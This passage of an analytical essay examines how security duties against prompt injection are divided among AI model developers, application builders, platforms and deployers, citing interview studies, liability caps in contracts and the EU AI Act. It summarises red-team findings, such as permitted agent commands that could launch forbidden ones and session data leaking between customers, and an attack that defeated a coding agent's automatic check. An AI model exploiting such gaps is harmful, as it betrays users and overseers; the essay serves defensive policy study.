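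The team had also relied on the layer below, assuming that the company's cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had hosted other applications safely. The monitoring there checked for suspicious traffic from outside, but the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, so they raised no alarm.

The other product was a platform that let customers build their own agents. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they assumed that customers would add safeguards before deploying an agent. Eykholt and colleagues ran their own commands on the platform's computers and found that data remained after a session ended, so one customer might see another's data. Customers could not have fixed this storage problem because only the platform controlled the storage.

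This is the clearest evidence that AI developers leave work to other layers. The application's builders relied on the user above and the infrastructure below, and the platform's builders relied on the application. It is less clear that they were free riding, meaning that they would have done more if they had expected less from others. The assistant's team had put real work into a list of permitted commands but had not realised that some of them could launch forbidden ones. A team that misjudges a risk needs better tools or advice, and changing who is accountable may not help it much. Eykholt and colleagues recommend ready-made sandboxes that developers can add without being security experts.

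Two products are also a small sample, and researchers choose what to attack. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) surveyed the code of 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality checks were common but covered some parts of the agents' work much better than others. It did not establish whether the developers expected someone else to cover the rest.

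### What developers say about whose job it is

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should prevent it.

An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework, because others had made it. He also did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus thought he was describing the facts as he saw them, not making excuses. They attribute his attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers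 can work on one without understanding the others. A table that assigns each control to one owner divides safety work in a similar way.

An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), likewise found that developers who wanted to prevent harm still left the main responsibility to users, however responsible they felt themselves. One developer who worked on AI for healthcare did feel directly responsible for the well-being of some users. Both studies predate today's agents, and neither was about jailbreaks or prompt injection.

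*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 developers who build software on models that others have trained, a position closer to the retailer's. Eight said they relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to prevent failures. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

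Most companies that relied on a supplier still did some safety work themselves. Fourteen of the 16 tested their systems for failures, and seven filtered what went into or came out of the model. They did the least at the start, where only five mentioned studying information about a model's risks, even though choosing a more resistant model can prevent a large share of successful injections.

Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 developers, 87 percent of whom rated malicious use of their software as a very or extremely important concern. Yet 27 percent gave a low priority to testing for misuse, compared with 16 percent for testing for problems with the model's own behaviour. This fits the idea that companies work harder on failures that hurt their own product. However, more than 80 percent agreed that they lacked staff for this work, and 74 percent that they lacked money or time, so some may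 skip misuse tests for lack of resources, whether or not the model's supplier runs them.

Stated intentions are a poor guide to what people do. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied staff who monitor companies' networks for attacks. Nearly all of them recommended having language models look up reliable documents before answering, but only one reported using this safeguard.

### Contracts

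A developer can use its contracts to limit how much it loses when a model fails. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 left customers to judge whether the model's output was suitable for their purpose. With some exceptions, the terms also limited each side's liability to about a year of the customer's fees.

Suppose the retailer pays a developer $60,000 a year under such terms, and a leak costs $9 million. The developer would owe the retailer at most $60,000, less than 1 percent of the loss. In Holmstrom's analysis, each party's effort depends on its share of the loss, so the developer would have almost no reason to prevent leaks. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and the contract does not bind injured people who never signed it.

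Both companies did promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Model developers can evidently accept liability when customers want it badly enough, but that promise does not help a retailer whose agent has leaked customer records.

Standard terms that limit a company's liability are only weak evidence that it puts little effort into safety. Software companies, including ones that spend heavily on security, have long used such terms. The terms show who pays after a failure, but companies may have other reasons to prevent one.

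### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, so several companies can have duties for the same product. A "provider" develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses a system in its work. The retailer that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer of that agent, and the model developer would be the provider of the model.

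| Who | Main duties that bear on attacks |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Make the system accurate, robust and resistant to attacks |
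| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical help they will give. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take over the provider's duties.

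The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

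An agent that answers customers' email is probably not high-risk under the Act. The Act would require the retailer to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, but not to limit where the agent can send replies. It has no separate category for a cloud company that only hosts somebody else's model. The most demanding duties to resist attacks would therefore fall on the developer. Neither Laufer and colleagues nor Tsoy found that a floor on the developer alone lowers protection.

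For high-risk systems, the Act puts requirements on both the developer and the company that builds on its model, which is closer to the arrangement that did best in Laufer and colleagues' analysis. But the later company may not know enough to meet its share. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may keep risks confidential, they may be unaware of them, or a risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. The Act's information duties address the first problem but help less with the third, as in Anthropic's coding test, where a filter against one kind of attack made another kind easier.

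### Why model developers spend so much anyway

Model developers have done a great deal to counter prompt injection, even though the retailer can limit its agent and the contract limits the developer's losses. Companies therefore don't always leave work to others when they can. The developers do not publish what they spend on this, but attacks on their newest models succeed less often, which is hard to explain without large and sustained work. Google says it continually updates its protection for Workspace, its email and office software, including training on artificial attacks and fixed rules about which tools an agent may use together.

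Some developers have also taken over work from their users. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve commands. Since mid-August 2026 it has defaulted to Auto Mode, which replaces many of those requests with an automatic check. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic paid an outside firm to test Auto Mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded.

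The most convincing explanation is that developers sell agents themselves. Anthropic also built Claude Code, and Google built Gemini in Workspace, so each has to deal with customers' complaints when its application fails. Better training for its own agent then protects every other company that uses the same model. This would explain why the developers work hardest on coding, browsing and office tasks. A retailer with an unusual kind of agent would then benefit less.

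Enterprise sales probably matter too. A bank choosing between models can compare published test results, and a developer that scores badly may lose the contract. But this incentive rewards good scores, which can differ from actual safety. Soon after the test of Auto Mode, the researcher Johann Rehberger designed an attack that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of tries. A buyer who had read only the earlier test result might have dropped a useful precaution.

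Reputation is a less dependable motive. One of Widder and Nafus's participants worried that flaws in the code would make his company look bad. But Google announced no fix when several news outlets criticised its refusal to change Gemini. Legal pressure may also have contributed since August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so not all of this work is voluntary.

In Varian's total-effort model, one company does all the work and the others free ride, so free riding can occur even when developers spend heavily. Developers with popular agents of their own may be in that company's position. If so, much of the neglect should be among the companies that build on their models. Interviews by Gao and colleagues offer some support for this, but they also show that most of those companies still test their own systems, which the simple model would not predict.

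### The comparison nobody has made

No published study has compared how much safety work AI companies did before and after adopting a rule that each control has one owner. CoSAI's framework is only about six months old, and the closest research was designed for other purposes. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes safety tests for applications, warns that such tests could shift the burden of evaluation away from model developers but does not measure whether this happens. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* leaves the effect of roles and accountability on safeguards to future work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) still relies on Widder and Nafus's interviews for the claim that modular software spreads responsibility too thinly.

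A useful study would compare companies that adopt the rule with similar companies that don't. Researchers would need to record which controls each layer runs, what it spends on them and how many attacks get through the whole product, before the change and a year or two after. Counting controls alone wouldn't distinguish losing a duplicate filter from losing an address rule. Researchers could help explain the results by using the method of Eykholt and colleagues, who attacked the finished product and then asked each team what it had expected others to do.
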